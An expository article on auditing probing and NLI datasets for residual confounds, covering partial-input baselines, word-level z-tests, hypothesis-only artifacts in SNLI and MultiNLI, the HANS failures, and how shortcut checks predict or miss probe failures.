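# Auditing a probing dataset for residual confounds before fitting probes

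## Probing datasets, confounds and the checks that can find them

A probe is a small classifier, usually linear, that researchers train on a language model's internal activations to predict some property of the text the model is processing. Some probes predict whether a statement is true, a request is harmful or a model's answer is deceptive. Tsatsos notes in *Linear Probes Transfer from Base to Distilled Language Models despite Rotation* (2026) that probes need only a few hundred labelled examples to train and one matrix multiplication per input to run. This makes them attractive for monitoring and outside audits.

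What a probe detects depends on its training examples. If the harmful requests in the training set are shorter than the harmless ones, or all come from one website, the probe can learn to detect length or source instead of harmfulness. It can then score very well on that dataset and fail on data from elsewhere. Auditing the dataset means checking the examples for such correlations before fitting a probe.

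### Activations, layers and linear probes

A language model splits its input into tokens (words or pieces of words) and replaces each token with a list of numbers, its embedding. These numbers pass through a stack of layers, 26 in the small model Gemma 3 1B and 40 in Qwen3-14B. Each layer adds its output to a running sum, the residual stream. The activation at a layer is the value of this sum after that layer. In Qwen2.5-Math-7B, one of the models that Tsatsos probed, each token's activation at a layer is a vector of 3,584 numbers. Activations also reflect the preceding tokens, whereas an embedding reflects only its own token.

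To fit a probe, a researcher picks a layer, reduces each text to one vector (often the activation at the last token, or an average over the last few) and trains a classifier on the vectors. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a review of interpretability research, writes the linear probe as

$$\hat{y} = g(W_{\text{probe}}h_{\ell} + b_{\text{probe}}),$$

where $h_\ell$ is the activation at layer $\ell$, training sets the weights $W_{\text{probe}}$ and the offset $b_{\text{probe}}$, and $g$ turns the result into a prediction. With two classes this is just a weighted sum and a cut-off. High accuracy means that a linear rule can read the property off the activations. It does not mean that the model uses the property for anything, and low accuracy may only mean that the probe was too simple.

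The labels in a probing dataset come from outside the model. As the survey *Probing Classifiers* (2021) points out, someone must decide in advance which property, or target concept, to look for. The dataset's builders then need texts that have the property and texts that lack it. They may write these by hand, fill in templates, generate them with a language model, or take one existing collection per class. For harmful requests, Wang, Wei and colleagues (2025), in *False Sense of Security*, used an existing collection of malicious prompts and another of ordinary prompts.

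Two collections that differ in harm can also differ in length, topic, format and source (the original dataset or procedure an example came from). These are nuisance variables, meaning properties of an example other than the target concept. A nuisance variable that predicts the label is a confound, and it is a residual confound if it still predicts the label after the builders have tried to balance it. A shortcut is a confound that a trained classifier relies on. Finding a confound in the data doesn't show that a classifier relies on it, and much of the difficulty lies in determining whether one does.

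### A probe that learns length

Suppose someone wants a truth probe and writes 400 statements, half of them true. The true ones are short, such as "Copper is a good conductor of electricity." The writer pads the false ones to make them sound plausible, as in "Copper, unlike most other metals, does not conduct electricity at room temperature." True statements average 6 words and false ones 14, with a standard deviation of 2 words in each class, so the classes are 4 standard deviations apart in length. Suppose also that the activations reflect length cleanly but truth only faintly, with the classes 1 standard deviation apart along an independent "truth" direction. If the two classes form round Gaussian clouds of equal width, the best linear classifier weights each direction by the gap between the classes, so length gets a weight of 4 and truth a weight of 1.

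The usual score for such a classifier is AUROC, the chance that it ranks a random positive example (here, a false statement) above a random negative one. Guessing gives 0.5, and ranking every pair backwards gives 0. For Gaussian scores whose class means are $d$ standard deviations apart, AUROC is $\Phi(d/\sqrt{2})$, where $\Phi$ is the standard normal distribution function. On held-out statements by the same writer, $d = (4\cdot4 + 1\cdot1)/\sqrt{17} \approx 4.1$. If new statements have equal lengths in both classes, the length term vanishes and $d \approx 0.24$. If the true statements are instead the long ones, $d \approx -3.6$.

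| Test statements (invented) | Probe | Length alone | Truth direction alone |
|---|---|---|---|
| Held out, same writer | 0.998 | 0.998 | 0.760 |
| New, equal lengths | 0.568 | 0.500 | 0.760 |
| New, true ones longer | 0.005 | 0.002 | 0.760 |

The problem isn't visible in the top row because the held-out statements share the writer's habit, so "long means false" is a correct rule for them too. More held-out examples or repeated cross-validation would only measure the wrong thing more precisely. This kind of evaluation is an in-distribution test. The rule can fail only in an out-of-distribution test, which uses data collected or built differently from the training data. Wang and colleagues measured accuracies above 98% in distribution, and between 0% and 43% on malicious prompts from two collections that were not used to train the probes.

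Part of such a drop may come from the cut-off rather than the ranking. When Tsatsos set a cut-off that flagged 90% of the unsafe prompts in one benchmark, it flagged only 19% to 34% of the toxic prompts in another, although AUROC there was still 0.67 to 0.84. AUROC does not depend on a cut-off, so it is safer for comparing datasets.

The copper dataset is less exaggerated than it looks. HaluEval is a benchmark of correct and hallucinated (fluent but false) answers, and in its question-answering part the false answers average 11.2 words, against 2.3 for the correct ones. *Judging by the Cover* (Namjoo, Ogasawara and colleagues, 2026) separated the two classes with an AUROC of 0.973 using six surface features, such as word count and number of negations, without using the question. *The Illusion of Progress* (2025) likewise found that simple length statistics often match more elaborate hallucination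 detectors. Length also generalizes poorly. *Reasoning Concentrates Errors, and Self-Consistency Never Notices* (2026) compared signals for how confident one should be in a model's answers. Length lost the most performance outside its original domain in six of eight models and nearly tied for the largest loss in the other two.

### Four families of check

A **partial-input baseline** is a classifier that receives only a part of each example that should not suffice to determine the label. *Misleading Failures of Partial-input Baselines* (Feng, Wallace and Boyd-Graber, 2019) describes the procedure, which is to reduce the training and test examples to that part, train a new model on the reduced training set, and evaluate it on the reduced test set. TurnTrout's *Gaming TruthfulQA* (2025) showed that a decision tree can reach 79.6% on the original multiple-choice version of TruthfulQA, a benchmark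 of common misconceptions, with the question hidden. The check cannot detect patterns that span the visible and hidden parts. Feng and colleagues demonstrated this by planting a code word in each half of their examples so that only the pair gave the label. A classifier given either half alone scored at chance, even though the task was trivial with the full examples. It is also unclear which part to hide when each example is a single statement.

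**Word-level tests** check, one word at a time, whether a word occurs with one label more often than chance allows. They produce a list that a person can read and dispute. For example, in the newer two-choice TruthfulQA, 25% of the true answers open with a negation, compared with 6% of the false ones, according to the project page *judging by the cover*. These tests can miss a cue that is spread thinly over many words or depends on a combination of them. A flagged word may also be a proxy for something else. In *Reasoning Concentrates Errors, and Self-Consistency Never Notices*, counts of hedges such as "maybe" and "wait" gave an AUROC of 0.807 for one model, which fell to 0.474 after the researchers removed the effect of length.

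**Lexical and input-layer baselines.** A bag-of-words baseline pools evidence from all the words in a text by fitting an ordinary classifier to counts of words or short word sequences, ignoring their order in the sentence. TF-IDF is a common weighting that reduces the influence of words found in most texts and increases that of rare ones. An input-layer probe pools evidence from token embeddings or first-layer activations, before the model has done much computation, so it also detects similarity of meaning between words. Leung (2026), in *A probe at layer 0 is a lie detector for your experiment*, trained a sentiment probe on the embeddings of Gemma 3 1B and got 100% on adjectives that never occurred in training, because the embedding of "glorious" is already close to that of "wonderful". When Leung changed the label so that "not" reversed it, the embedding probe fell to exactly 50%, while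 probes at higher layers reached 100% by layer 8. These baselines can therefore miss a confound, just as they can miss a target concept, if the model has to compose it from several words.

The text-baseline margin is the gap between the probe's score and that of the best classifier given only the text or its metadata. Conditional probing refines this by measuring what the activations add for a classifier that already has the words. Tsatsos found margins of 0.15 to 0.20 AUROC on XSTest, a set of safe and unsafe prompts that share alarming words, compared with 0.03 to 0.20 on prompts from other benchmarks.

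**Nuisance-only classifiers** ignore the wording and predict the label from nuisance variables alone, such as length, source, punctuation and number of answer options. On the copper dataset, word count alone would reveal the label. Mutual information, which measures how much one variable reveals about another, can express this dependence as a single number. The worst outcome is perfect aliasing, where two candidate labels agree on every training example, so nobody can tell from the data which one the probe learned. *Linear Probes Detect Task Format, Not Reasoning Mode in Language Model Hidden States* (Sahoo, Jain and colleagues, 2026) examines such a case, in which each type of reasoning had its own source dataset. Nuisance-only classifiers can test only the variables that somebody thought to record.

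### What a result licenses

The model computes its activations from the text, so any textual confound may be present in them. *Language Models are Injective and Hence Invertible* (Nikolaou, Mencattini and colleagues, 2025) proved that in standard transformers different prompts almost surely produce different activations at the last token, and it demonstrated exact recovery of prompts from the activations at all positions of a layer. Information can be present without being easy to read out linearly, but linear readout often requires little of the network. In a simulation in *Is a Linear Probe Evidence of a Linear Representation?* (Kutluozen, Internò and Klindt, 2026), a linear readout recovered the underlying variables almost perfectly from an untrained random network about 100 units wide. *Probing the Probing Paradigm* (2020) found that trained models encode even a property that is pure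 noise with respect to their task. It is prudent to assume that a probe can pick up whatever a text classifier can.

A positive result shows that a shortcut is available, not that the probe uses it. Srikanth and Rudinger (2022), in *Partial-input baselines show that NLI models can ignore context, but they don't*, call strong partial-input baselines "agnostic warning signs" for this reason. *Measuring and Improving Attentiveness to Partial Inputs with Counterfactuals* (2023) covered more tasks and found that reliance on the shortcut varies with the task and the data. Probes can also make little use of an available shortcut. In *Grounding Probes* (2026), length alone detected hallucinated responses at 0.664 AUROC, but the probe's AUROC fell only from 0.894 to 0.881 when the researchers compared responses of similar length.

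In the most telling test, Namjoo and colleagues trained nine linear classifiers on TruthfulQA answers, each using the frozen representations of a different model, and tested them on 131 new pairs in which the surface cues pointed to the wrong answer. The classifier built on Llama-3.2-3B was correct on 26.7% of the pairs, well below the 50% expected by chance. The one built on BGE-Multi-Gemma2 was correct on 63.4%, about the same as on naturally written pairs. Both classifiers had the same training data and therefore the same audit score.

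A text classifier can succeed for legitimate reasons. Braun (2026), in *Excess Separability*, requires that a person with only the text of an item could do no better than chance at guessing its label. This suits Braun's problem of determining whether a model saw the item during training, which the wording should not reveal. It does not suit a dataset of harmful requests, because a request's wording determines whether it is harmful, and some of the words that predict harm are part of the concept. Namjoo and colleagues make a similar concession about negation in TruthfulQA, where "no" is often the right reply to a misconception.

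A negative result shows only that this check did not find a confound. *The Hallucination Signal Is a Mean Shift* (2026) reports AUROCs of 0.546, 0.610 and 0.511 for length alone on three benchmarks, more than 0.34 below the probes, and concludes that this rules out length shortcuts. These results do rule out length as the main explanation of the probes' scores, but they don't rule out confounds in wording, or length confounds in other data. The 0.610 is for the dialogue part of HaluEval, whose question-answering part is so lopsided.

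A probe's margin over a nuisance baseline needs similar care, because it depends on how the baseline was built. In Braun's simulations with no real effect, a test based on this margin had a false positive rate of 3% to 99%, depending on how many features the baseline had.

### Three grades of evidence

How well a check predicts a probe's failure is therefore an empirical question. Three grades of evidence can support the claim that a check predicted a failure.

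*Advance evidence* comes from a check that someone ran before anyone knew how the probe would perform on data from other sources. Because of this timing, nobody could have chosen the check to fit a known failure.

*Retrospective evidence* comes from a check run afterwards on the same training data. Wang and colleagues fitted word-count classifiers only after their probes collapsed. Such a check needs only the training data, so it would have given the same result earlier. But the researchers already knew that something was wrong, and they had many possible checks to choose from.

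*Sorting evidence* requires several datasets and a check that separates those whose probes failed from those whose probes held up. It is the only grade of evidence that accounts for false alarms. Suppose a bag-of-words baseline scores above 0.9 on nine of ten datasets whose probes fail, and on eight of ten whose probes hold up. Each of those nine failures would look well predicted on its own, but a high score would raise the odds of failure by a factor of only 9/8. Sorting evidence can be advance or retrospective, and advance evidence is clearly better.

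Even checks that sorted every dataset correctly would leave some failures unexplained. Namjoo and colleagues' TruthfulQA classifiers shared one training set, but only one of them followed the surface cues. Checking the training set alone could not have shown which one.

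## Natural language inference: classifiers that see half the input

Partial-input baselines have the longest history in natural language inference (NLI), the task of deciding whether one sentence follows from another. Most classifiers in this literature are whole networks trained on text, not probes on frozen activations, but their training examples have separable parts, as many probing examples do. Researchers later tested the trained networks on sentence pairs designed to make them fail, so one can compare the baseline scores with those failures.

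Each NLI example has a premise, a hypothesis and a label. The label is *entailment* if the hypothesis is definitely true given the premise, *contradiction* if it is definitely not true, and *neutral* if it might be true. In the Stanford NLI corpus (SNLI), which has about 570,000 pairs, the premises are photo captions, and crowd workers wrote three hypotheses for each caption, one per label. For the caption "A woman selling bamboo sticks talking to two men on a loading dock", the entailed hypothesis is "There are at least three people on a loading dock", the neutral one is "A woman is selling bamboo sticks to help provide for her family", and the contradiction is "A woman is not taking money for any of her sticks." A successor, MultiNLI, used the same procedure with premises from fiction, letters, telephone speech and other genres.

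A hypothesis without its premise should reveal very little about the label. "A man is asleep" is true of some photos and false of others. The labels are also about equally common, because each caption has one hypothesis per label. A classifier given only the hypothesis should therefore score close to the majority-class baseline, which is the accuracy of always predicting the most common label (34.3% on the SNLI test set).

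### What the hypotheses give away

In *Annotation Artifacts in Natural Language Inference Data*, Gururangan, Swayamdipta and colleagues (2018) trained fastText, an off-the-shelf classifier that uses single words and adjacent word pairs, on the hypotheses alone. It reached 67.0% accuracy on SNLI. On MultiNLI, where always guessing the majority class gives about 35%, it reached 53.9% on test pairs from the training genres and 52.3% on pairs from other genres. Accuracy fell so little on the new genres because their hypotheses were written by the same procedure, so an out-of-distribution test that changes only the genre can miss this kind of shortcut.

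The workers had habits for each type of hypothesis. For entailment, they generalized, turning a dog into an "animal" and a beach into "outdoors". For neutral hypotheses, they added details that the caption left open, such as "tall", "sad" or a purpose. For contradictions, they negated the caption or said that everyone was asleep. Some of this probably came from the instructions, whose worked example turned two dogs running through a field into "There are animals outdoors." Both "animal" and "outdoors" were among the five words most characteristic of entailment in SNLI. Neutral hypotheses also tended to be longer, with a median of 9 tokens, while 60% of entailed ones had 7 or fewer. Even the words most indicative of a label were fairly rare, so fastText's score came from many small habits.

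In *Hypothesis Only Baselines in Natural Language Inference*, Poliak, Naradowsky and colleagues (2018) trained a neural sentence encoder on only the hypotheses of ten datasets. It reached 69.0% accuracy on SNLI and beat the majority-class baseline on six of the ten. The causes varied. One dataset's builders had made non-entailed hypotheses by swapping in a wrong word, which produced sentences like "That is the way the system creations", so bad grammar revealed the label. Another dataset had hypotheses about whether a participant in an event was sentient or aware of it. The encoder scored 86.6% on that dataset, against 65.4% for the majority class, partly because it could exploit facts such as experts being sentient and campaigns not. Poliak and colleagues regard this as a different kind of bias because it reflects knowledge about the world.

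One of the four datasets on which the encoder only matched the majority class tests what a pronoun refers to. The hypothesis repeats the premise with the pronoun replaced by a possible referent, as in "People raise dogs because dogs are obedient." A person could often judge that sentence without the premise, but the encoder scored 49.95%. The best published model that saw both sentences did no better. A score at chance can therefore mean that the classifier was too weak to use the information it was given.

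### The hard subset

To test whether full models rely on these cues, Gururangan and colleagues split the test sets into "easy" examples, which fastText had labelled correctly from the hypothesis, and "hard" ones, which it had not. They then trained three leading NLI models on complete premise-hypothesis pairs. In *HypoNLI*, Liu, Zheng and colleagues (2020) later ran newer pretrained models, including BERT and RoBERTa, on the same hard subset of SNLI.

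| Model | Accuracy on all SNLI test pairs (%) | Accuracy on the hard subset (%) |
|---|---|---|
| DAM | 84.7 | 69.4 |
| ESIM | 85.8 | 71.3 |
| DIIN | 86.5 | 72.7 |
| BERT | 90.5 | 80.3 |
| RoBERTa | 91.7 | 82.7 |

Gururangan and colleagues' conclusion that the models "rely heavily" on artifacts seems too strong. The hard subset contains only pairs that fastText misclassifies, so a model that had learned only fastText's rule would score 0% on it. The three original models scored about 70%, so they must have used the premise for most of these pairs. Some of the drop may also be unrelated to shortcuts, because ambiguous or mislabelled pairs are more likely to end up in the hard subset.

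The hypothesis-only score was also a poor guide to the size of the effect. It was 33 points above the majority class on SNLI and only about 18 on MultiNLI, yet the gap between easy and hard accuracy was larger on MultiNLI for all three models (24 to 30 points, against 21 to 23 on SNLI). The hard subset also consists of test pairs written by the same crowd workers, and it was selected with the same hypothesis-only classifier whose usefulness as a warning is being evaluated.

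Deleting the give-away examples before training has had mixed results. Liu and colleagues removed every SNLI training pair whose hypothesis contained a phrase that went with one label more than 70% of the time, which left 44% of the data. ESIM then scored 68.8% on their own, stricter hard subset, compared with 64.2% after training on a random sample of equal size and 68.2% after training on all the data. Its accuracy on the whole test set fell from 87.6% with all the data to 83.8%. Gururangan and colleagues had warned that deletion can also create new cues. For example, removing all contradictions containing "no" makes the word a sign of the other two labels. Rewording does not easily remove the cues either. *Dissecting vocabulary biases datasets through statistical testing and automated data augmentation* (Nguyen, 2023) added copies of the SNLI hypotheses with words replaced by similar ones,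 but the most effective variant lowered hypothesis-only accuracy only from 69.4% to 68.2%.

### HANS and the failure that the check missed

The best-known later failure involved a cue that no hypothesis-only classifier could have found. In *Right for the Wrong Reasons*, McCoy, Pavlick and Linzen (2019) suspected that NLI models predict entailment whenever all the words of the hypothesis occur in the premise. They built a test set, HANS, by writing 30 templates and generating 1,000 sentence pairs from each, all with complete word overlap. The premise entails the hypothesis in half of the pairs but not in the rest, such as "The doctor was paid by the actor" and "The doctor paid the actor."

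BERT, trained on MultiNLI, scored 84% on MultiNLI's test set. On entailed HANS pairs, it was right at least 95% of the time for each of the three kinds of overlap. On non-entailed pairs, it was right 16%, 4% and 16% of the time, where guessing gives 50%. When the two sentences differed only in who did what to whom, as in "The doctor saw the lawyer" and "The lawyer saw the doctor", its accuracy was 0%. Three older models did no better than 11% on any kind of non-entailed pair. Crowd workers averaged 76%, with nearly equal accuracy on both labels, so people find the pairs somewhat hard but don't share BERT's bias toward answering "entailed".

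MultiNLI had failed the hypothesis-only check a year before models trained on it failed on HANS. The first failure did not predict the second, because removing every cue from the hypotheses would not have changed their overlap with the premises.

Other simple checks would have found the overlap cue. Gururangan and colleagues noted in passing that 8.8% of entailed SNLI hypotheses use only words from their premise, compared with 0.2% of the rest, and that MultiNLI shows a similar trend. McCoy and colleagues counted 2,158 complete-overlap pairs in the MultiNLI training set that support the overlap rule and 261 that contradict it. Together, these pairs make up 0.6% of the training data. A classifier whose only input is whether the overlap is complete would barely beat the majority class over the whole dataset, even though its rule is right for 89% of the pairs to which it applies. An auditor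 who looks only at overall accuracy can therefore miss a rare cue that can ruin performance on a test set where every example has it.

The training data seems to have been the main problem. When McCoy and colleagues added 30,000 HANS-like pairs to MultiNLI, BERT scored 100% on all three kinds of non-entailed pair. The improvement did not always extend to sentence types missing from the added pairs, and accuracy on withheld passive sentences stayed at 0%. Using a bigger model did not solve the problem either, at least at first. *In-context Learning Generalizes, But Not Always Robustly* (2023) cites a comparison in which GPT-3 and the much smaller RoBERTa performed similarly on HANS after training on MultiNLI.

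### The dispute over passing and failing

Feng and colleagues, who planted code words that no check of one half can detect, also looked for a natural cue in SNLI that spans both halves. They gave a BERT classifier the hypothesis plus the last noun of the premise. Accuracy rose from 70.1% to 74.6%, so the extra word let the classifier solve 15% of the pairs it could not solve from the hypothesis alone. For example, it labelled "The young boy is crying" a contradiction once it also had the word "camera", apparently because children in captions smile at cameras. Feng and colleagues call this an artifact because the noun looks useless to a person. One could reply that the noun is weak but real evidence about the photo. Either way, the hard subset still contains pairs that a model can solve without understanding the premise.

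Builders who use the check as a filter face a related problem, because a dataset that is hard for the filtering classifiers can still contain shortcuts. Feng and colleagues point to SWAG, a multiple-choice dataset whose builders selected wrong answers that fooled a set of partial-input classifiers. BERT still solved it easily with the full input.

Srikanth and Rudinger raise the opposite objection, that a failed check reveals little about the trained model. They took SNLI pairs that a hypothesis-only model or a bag-of-words model had labelled correctly, kept the hypothesis, and rewrote the premise by hand so that a different label became correct. In one pair, the hypothesis describes a girl riding her ox in a desert, and the edit moved the premise from a green field to the Sahara. A model that ignored the premise would keep its old answer and be wrong. RoBERTa gave the new correct label for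 73% of the 300 edited SNLI pairs. Its accuracy was highest (90%) when a contradiction became an entailment and lowest (42%) when a neutral pair became an entailment.

That 73% is close to the 69% to 73% that the three original models scored on the hard subset. The two groups interpret these scores differently mainly because they compare them with different baselines. Gururangan and colleagues compared hard accuracy with easy accuracy of about 92% and concluded that the models rely heavily on artifacts. Srikanth and Rudinger concluded that their model uses the premise, since a model that ignored it would be expected to fail almost completely. Both sets of results fit a model that usually uses the premise but sometimes follows a strong cue in the hypothesis instead.

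*Measuring and Improving Attentiveness to Partial Inputs with Counterfactuals* comes closest to showing whether partial-input scores can sort datasets by how much full models rely on the shortcut, because it compares ten datasets from four tasks. Its test replaces the premise with one from a random other example, which almost always makes the correct answer "neutral", or its equivalent in the other tasks. It then measures the share of a model's non-neutral answers that change. Where a partial-input model beat the majority class by less than 10 points, nearly all full models changed their answers almost every time. Larger margins predicted little. MultiNLI models, with margins of 20 to 30 points, changed only 47% to 82% of their answers, but reading-comprehension models, with margins of 32 to 71 points, changed more than 95%. A small margin was therefore fairly good evidence against this one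 shortcut, but a large margin didn't establish that full models used it. Because two random sentences share few words, a model that relied entirely on word overlap could pass this test and still fail HANS.

### Language models as authors

Researchers now often have language models write their examples, but the problem remains. Proebsting and Poliak (2024), in *Hypothesis-only Biases in Large Language Model-Elicited Natural Language Inference*, gave GPT-4, Llama-2 and Mistral the instructions given to SNLI's crowd workers and collected about 134,000 training pairs from each. BERT classifiers trained on the hypotheses alone scored 96% on GPT-4's data, 91% on Llama's and 86% on Mistral's, compared with 72% on a same-sized subset of SNLI. GPT-4 used the phrase "swimming in a pool" in more than 10,000 contradictions, over a fifth of those it wrote.

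GPT-4's data also had the most accurate labels. Proebsting and Poliak agreed with 94% of them in a hand-checked sample, slightly more than for SNLI, so checking labels would not have revealed the shortcut. Testing on data from another author would not have revealed it either, because a hypothesis-only classifier trained on the human-written SNLI scored 88% on GPT-4's hypotheses, compared with 72% on SNLI itself. A probe that generalizes from human-written to model-written examples may just be using a cue that both share.

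A low hypothesis-only score is easy to misread. *SEA-NLI* (2026), which presents a dataset about Southeast Asian cultures, reports F1 scores of 21% to 29% for two 27-billion-parameter models given only the hypothesis. These scores are below the 33.3% expected from guessing, and the paper concludes that the dataset is robust against simple artifacts. That follows only if the models were first trained on hypotheses with their labels. A model that is only prompted has had no chance to learn which words go with which label in this dataset. It may also answer "neutral" by default when there is no premise, and always giving the same answer would yield an average F1 of about 17% over three equally common classes.

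A recent application of the method depended on the distinction between trained and merely prompted models. Xu and Gao (2026), in *Auditing Failure Attribution*, examined benchmarks in which a model reads the log of an AI agent's work and must find the step that caused a failure. Often this should require comparing steps. For example, an agent may say a book is ready to be placed although an earlier step noted that the book was not there. In one benchmark, whose builders had inserted the errors, a word-based classifier that scored each step in isolation found the faulty step in all 311 logs from one agent system and in 95% of 3,276 logs from another. In 310 of the 311 logs from the first system, the agent's written reasoning also stopped right after the faulty step because of how the builders had inserted the error.

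Models fine-tuned on these labels scored at least 99.7%, about 41 points above GPT-4.1. When Xu and Gao filled the later steps with plausible reasoning and left the error in place, the fine-tuned models lost 31 to 99 points, while models never trained on the labels lost at most 9. The check therefore correctly indicated a problem for models trained on this dataset. A probe always learns from its dataset's labels, so it is open to the same problem.

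Xu and Gao also trained a linear probe on the activations of Qwen3-8B for a second benchmark, which mixes inserted errors with natural ones. The probe found 78% of the inserted errors but only 31% of the natural ones. A classifier restricted to the words of the current step had a similar gap, finding 66% of the inserted errors and 20% of the natural ones, while GPT-4.1 found 48% and 55%. Subject matter explains some of the probe's gap, since the two kinds of error mostly came from different kinds of task. Among agentic tasks alone, the gap was 8.5 points instead of 47, and the remaining difference could be due to chance.

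### Applying the check to a probing dataset

Suppose a probe should detect whether a passage supports a model's answer to a question. Each example has a passage, a question and an answer, and no one of them should reveal the label. With three parts, Feng and colleagues' procedure becomes:

1. List every part of an example, including the system prompt and any fixed formatting, and decide which parts or combinations should not suffice to determine the label.
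2. Remove one part throughout and retrain on the rest. Running an existing classifier on shortened inputs is no substitute, because its errors may only reflect the unfamiliar format.
3. Restore that part and repeat with the next one. Then train on each part alone. *Auditing Tool Traces in Agentic LLMs* (2026) describes a "dilution effect", in which unrelated text from the other parts hides a cue confined to one of them.
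4. Compare each score with the majority class on the same test examples.

If the classifier does well without the passage, the supported and unsupported answers probably differ in style. If it does well without the answer, some passages or questions may lead to more errors than others. The model that wrote the answers may really have this pattern of errors, but a probe could still use it to predict labels without checking any answer against its passage.

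Examples that share a passage should all be in the training set or all in the test set. Otherwise a classifier can memorize passages, which can inflate its score. If each passage occurs once with each label, memorizing instead pushes the score below chance, which can hide a real cue. Sampling error also matters more than it did for SNLI, because probing datasets are small. With 100 test examples in two equal classes, guessing gives 50% with a standard error of 5 points, so a score of 57% is weak evidence of a cue.

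Running both a word-count classifier and a fine-tuned language model helps, since the weaker one may miss a cue that a probe could use. Relations between parts of the input need a separate test. In this example, one would count how many of the answer's words occur in the passage and compare the labels at each level of overlap, because an overall average could hide a rare but reliable cue. The test examples that the best partial-input classifier gets wrong are worth saving as a hard subset for testing the finished probe.

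## Word-by-word tests of label correlation

A hypothesis-only score can show that half of the input is enough to predict the label, but word-level tests show which words predict it. They also work on single statements and requests. For each word in the dataset, an auditor counts the labels of the examples that contain it and calculates whether the split could be due to chance.

### Competency problems

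The most widely copied version of the test comes from *Competency Problems* (Gardner, Merrill and colleagues, 2021). They start from the strong claim that no single word should carry any information about the label in a task that requires understanding language. With two equally common classes, every word should occur with each label 50% of the time. They call a task with this property a competency problem.

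Gardner and colleagues give the example of the word "amazing" in film reviews. Most reviews that contain it are positive, but a competent reader knows that it can also appear in a negated or sarcastic sentence and doesn't judge the review by that word alone. They accept that the correlation is useful to someone who only wants to sort reviews, but regard it as a "red herring" for anyone who wants to know whether a machine understands how language expresses sentiment.

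Real datasets depart from this ideal because people write and select the examples. Gardner and colleagues model the departure as rejection sampling. A writer draws an example from an unbiased pool. If it contains a certain word and has the negative label, the writer discards it with probability $r$ and draws again. Positive examples with the word always survive, while negative ones survive with probability $1-r$, so the share of positives among the surviving examples with the word is

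$$p(\text{positive}\mid\text{word}) = \frac{1}{1+(1-r)} = \frac{1}{2-r}.$$

A writer who discards a third of the negative examples ends up with 60% positives. The model is meant to approximate the result of human bias, not the psychology behind it. The formula does not include dataset size, so collecting more examples from the same writers does not change the bias. Adding writers helps if their habits differ, but less if they all read the same instructions.

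### The z-statistic

Let $n$ be the number of times a word $x$ occurs, $\hat{p}(y\mid x)$ the share of those occurrences with label $y$, and $p_0$ the share one would expect if the word were uninformative. The test statistic is

$$z = \frac{\hat{p}(y\mid x)-p_0}{\sqrt{p_0(1-p_0)/n}}.$$

The numerator is the gap between the observed and expected shares, and the denominator is the typical size of such a gap when it is due to chance alone.

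Suppose a word occurs 400 times in a dataset with two equal classes, and 230 of those occurrences are in positive examples. The share is 0.575 and the standard error is $0.5/\sqrt{400} = 0.025$, so $z = (0.575 - 0.5)/0.025 = 3.0$. For a word chosen in advance, this would be strong evidence of a correlation, since a gap at least this large in either direction occurs by chance only 0.27% of the time. But an auditor who tests 5,000 words should expect about 14 such gaps even if no word is correlated with the label.

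The Bonferroni correction deals with this by dividing the accepted error rate by the number of tests. An overall rate of 5% becomes 0.001% per word, which raises the threshold for $z$ from 1.96 to about 4.4, so the test doesn't flag the word. If the dataset were four times as large and the word occurred 1,600 times, in the same proportion across labels, $z$ would be 6.0 and the test would flag it.

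| Occurrences | $z$ if 57.5% are positive | Smallest share with one label that the test flags |
|---|---|---|
| 40 | 0.9 | 85% |
| 200 | 2.1 | 66% |
| 400 | 3.0 | 61% |
| 1,600 | 6.0 | 56% |
| 10,000 | 15.0 | 52% |

The word is equally useful to a classifier in every row. If it occurs in a tenth of the texts, the rule "positive if the word is present, otherwise negative" is right 51.5% of the time, regardless of dataset size. A larger dataset only makes the auditor more certain that the correlation exists, because $z$ increases with the square root of $n$. A list of flagged words should therefore also give each word's share and the number of texts that contain it.

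The dependence on size matters most for probing datasets, which often have only a few hundred examples. In a balanced two-class set, a word that occurs $n$ times, always with the same label, has $z = \sqrt{n}$, so with a threshold of 4.4 it needs 20 occurrences before the test can flag it. An exact binomial test lowers this only to 18. A small dataset can therefore contain dozens of words that occur far more often with one label but that the test doesn't flag, and a bag-of-words classifier may still do well on it.

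Several appearances of a word in one text share a label, so they are not independent evidence. Gardner and colleagues counted each appearance separately, but counting each text once is safer. The value of $p_0$ should match the class balance. In *CKBP v2*, Fang, Do and colleagues (2023) tested a set of about 5,000 statements of everyday knowledge, about 78% of them implausible. If they had set $p_0$ to 0.5, an uninformative word with 100 occurrences would have had a $z$ of 5.6 for "implausible". They used the class shares instead, ignored words with fewer than 20 occurrences, and flagged 83 of 3,852 words. They concluded that these words were too infrequent to harm the evaluation, but they did not measure how well a classifier could do with all 83 together.

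### Flagged words in real datasets

Gardner and colleagues applied the test to all 28,000 words in SNLI, with $p_0 = 1/3$ and an overall error rate of 1%. Earlier work had ranked words by pointwise mutual information, which in a balanced dataset depends only on $\hat{p}(y\mid x)$. That ranking favours words strongly correlated with one label, such as "nobody", which nearly always occurs in contradictions. The $z$-statistic also picked out many common words that are only slightly correlated with a label. "For" and "to" had the highest values for neutral pairs, and "there" had the highest for entailment.

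Some of these leanings may be too small to matter. With 28,000 tests the threshold is about 5, so a word that occurred 100,000 times would be flagged at a share of only 34.1%, against the expected 33.3%. Gardner and colleagues found far fewer flags in a random 24% of SNLI and took this as support for their result that larger datasets are more likely to have artifacts. That is true if an artifact is defined as a statistically significant deviation, but the workers' habits were the same in the sample as in the full dataset, which only gave more power to detect them.

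To test whether trained models learn the associations between flagged words and labels, Gardner and colleagues gave an SNLI model single-word inputs. For each label, they compared the 50 words with the highest $z$ and the 50 with the lowest. The model's average probability for the label was higher for the high-$z$ words, by 14.7 percentage points for entailment, 12.5 for contradiction and 7.9 for neutral. For a model trained on RTE, a similar task with about a hundredth of the data, the difference was 2.2 points. These results show that the models learned the associations but, as Gardner and colleagues acknowledge, not how much the associations matter in full sentences.

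*No More Distractions* (Chen, 2024) reports a small experiment on complete SNLI test pairs. For the most strongly flagged words, Chen compared a model's accuracy on pairs with the word's usual label and on pairs with another label. Accuracy dropped from 96% on the usual label to 71% on other labels for "friends", and from 98% to 85% for "sleeping", but only from 95% to 94% for "cat", so a high $z$ did not reliably indicate a large effect. After Chen duplicated training pairs in which ten flagged words had their less common labels, accuracy on the unusual pairs rose to 75% for "friends" and 89% for "sleeping", which suggests that the imbalance had caused part of the gap. The rest may arise because the unusual pairs are harder. Chen's tokenizer also cut "catch" down to "cat", so it is worth checking which words a flagged token matched.

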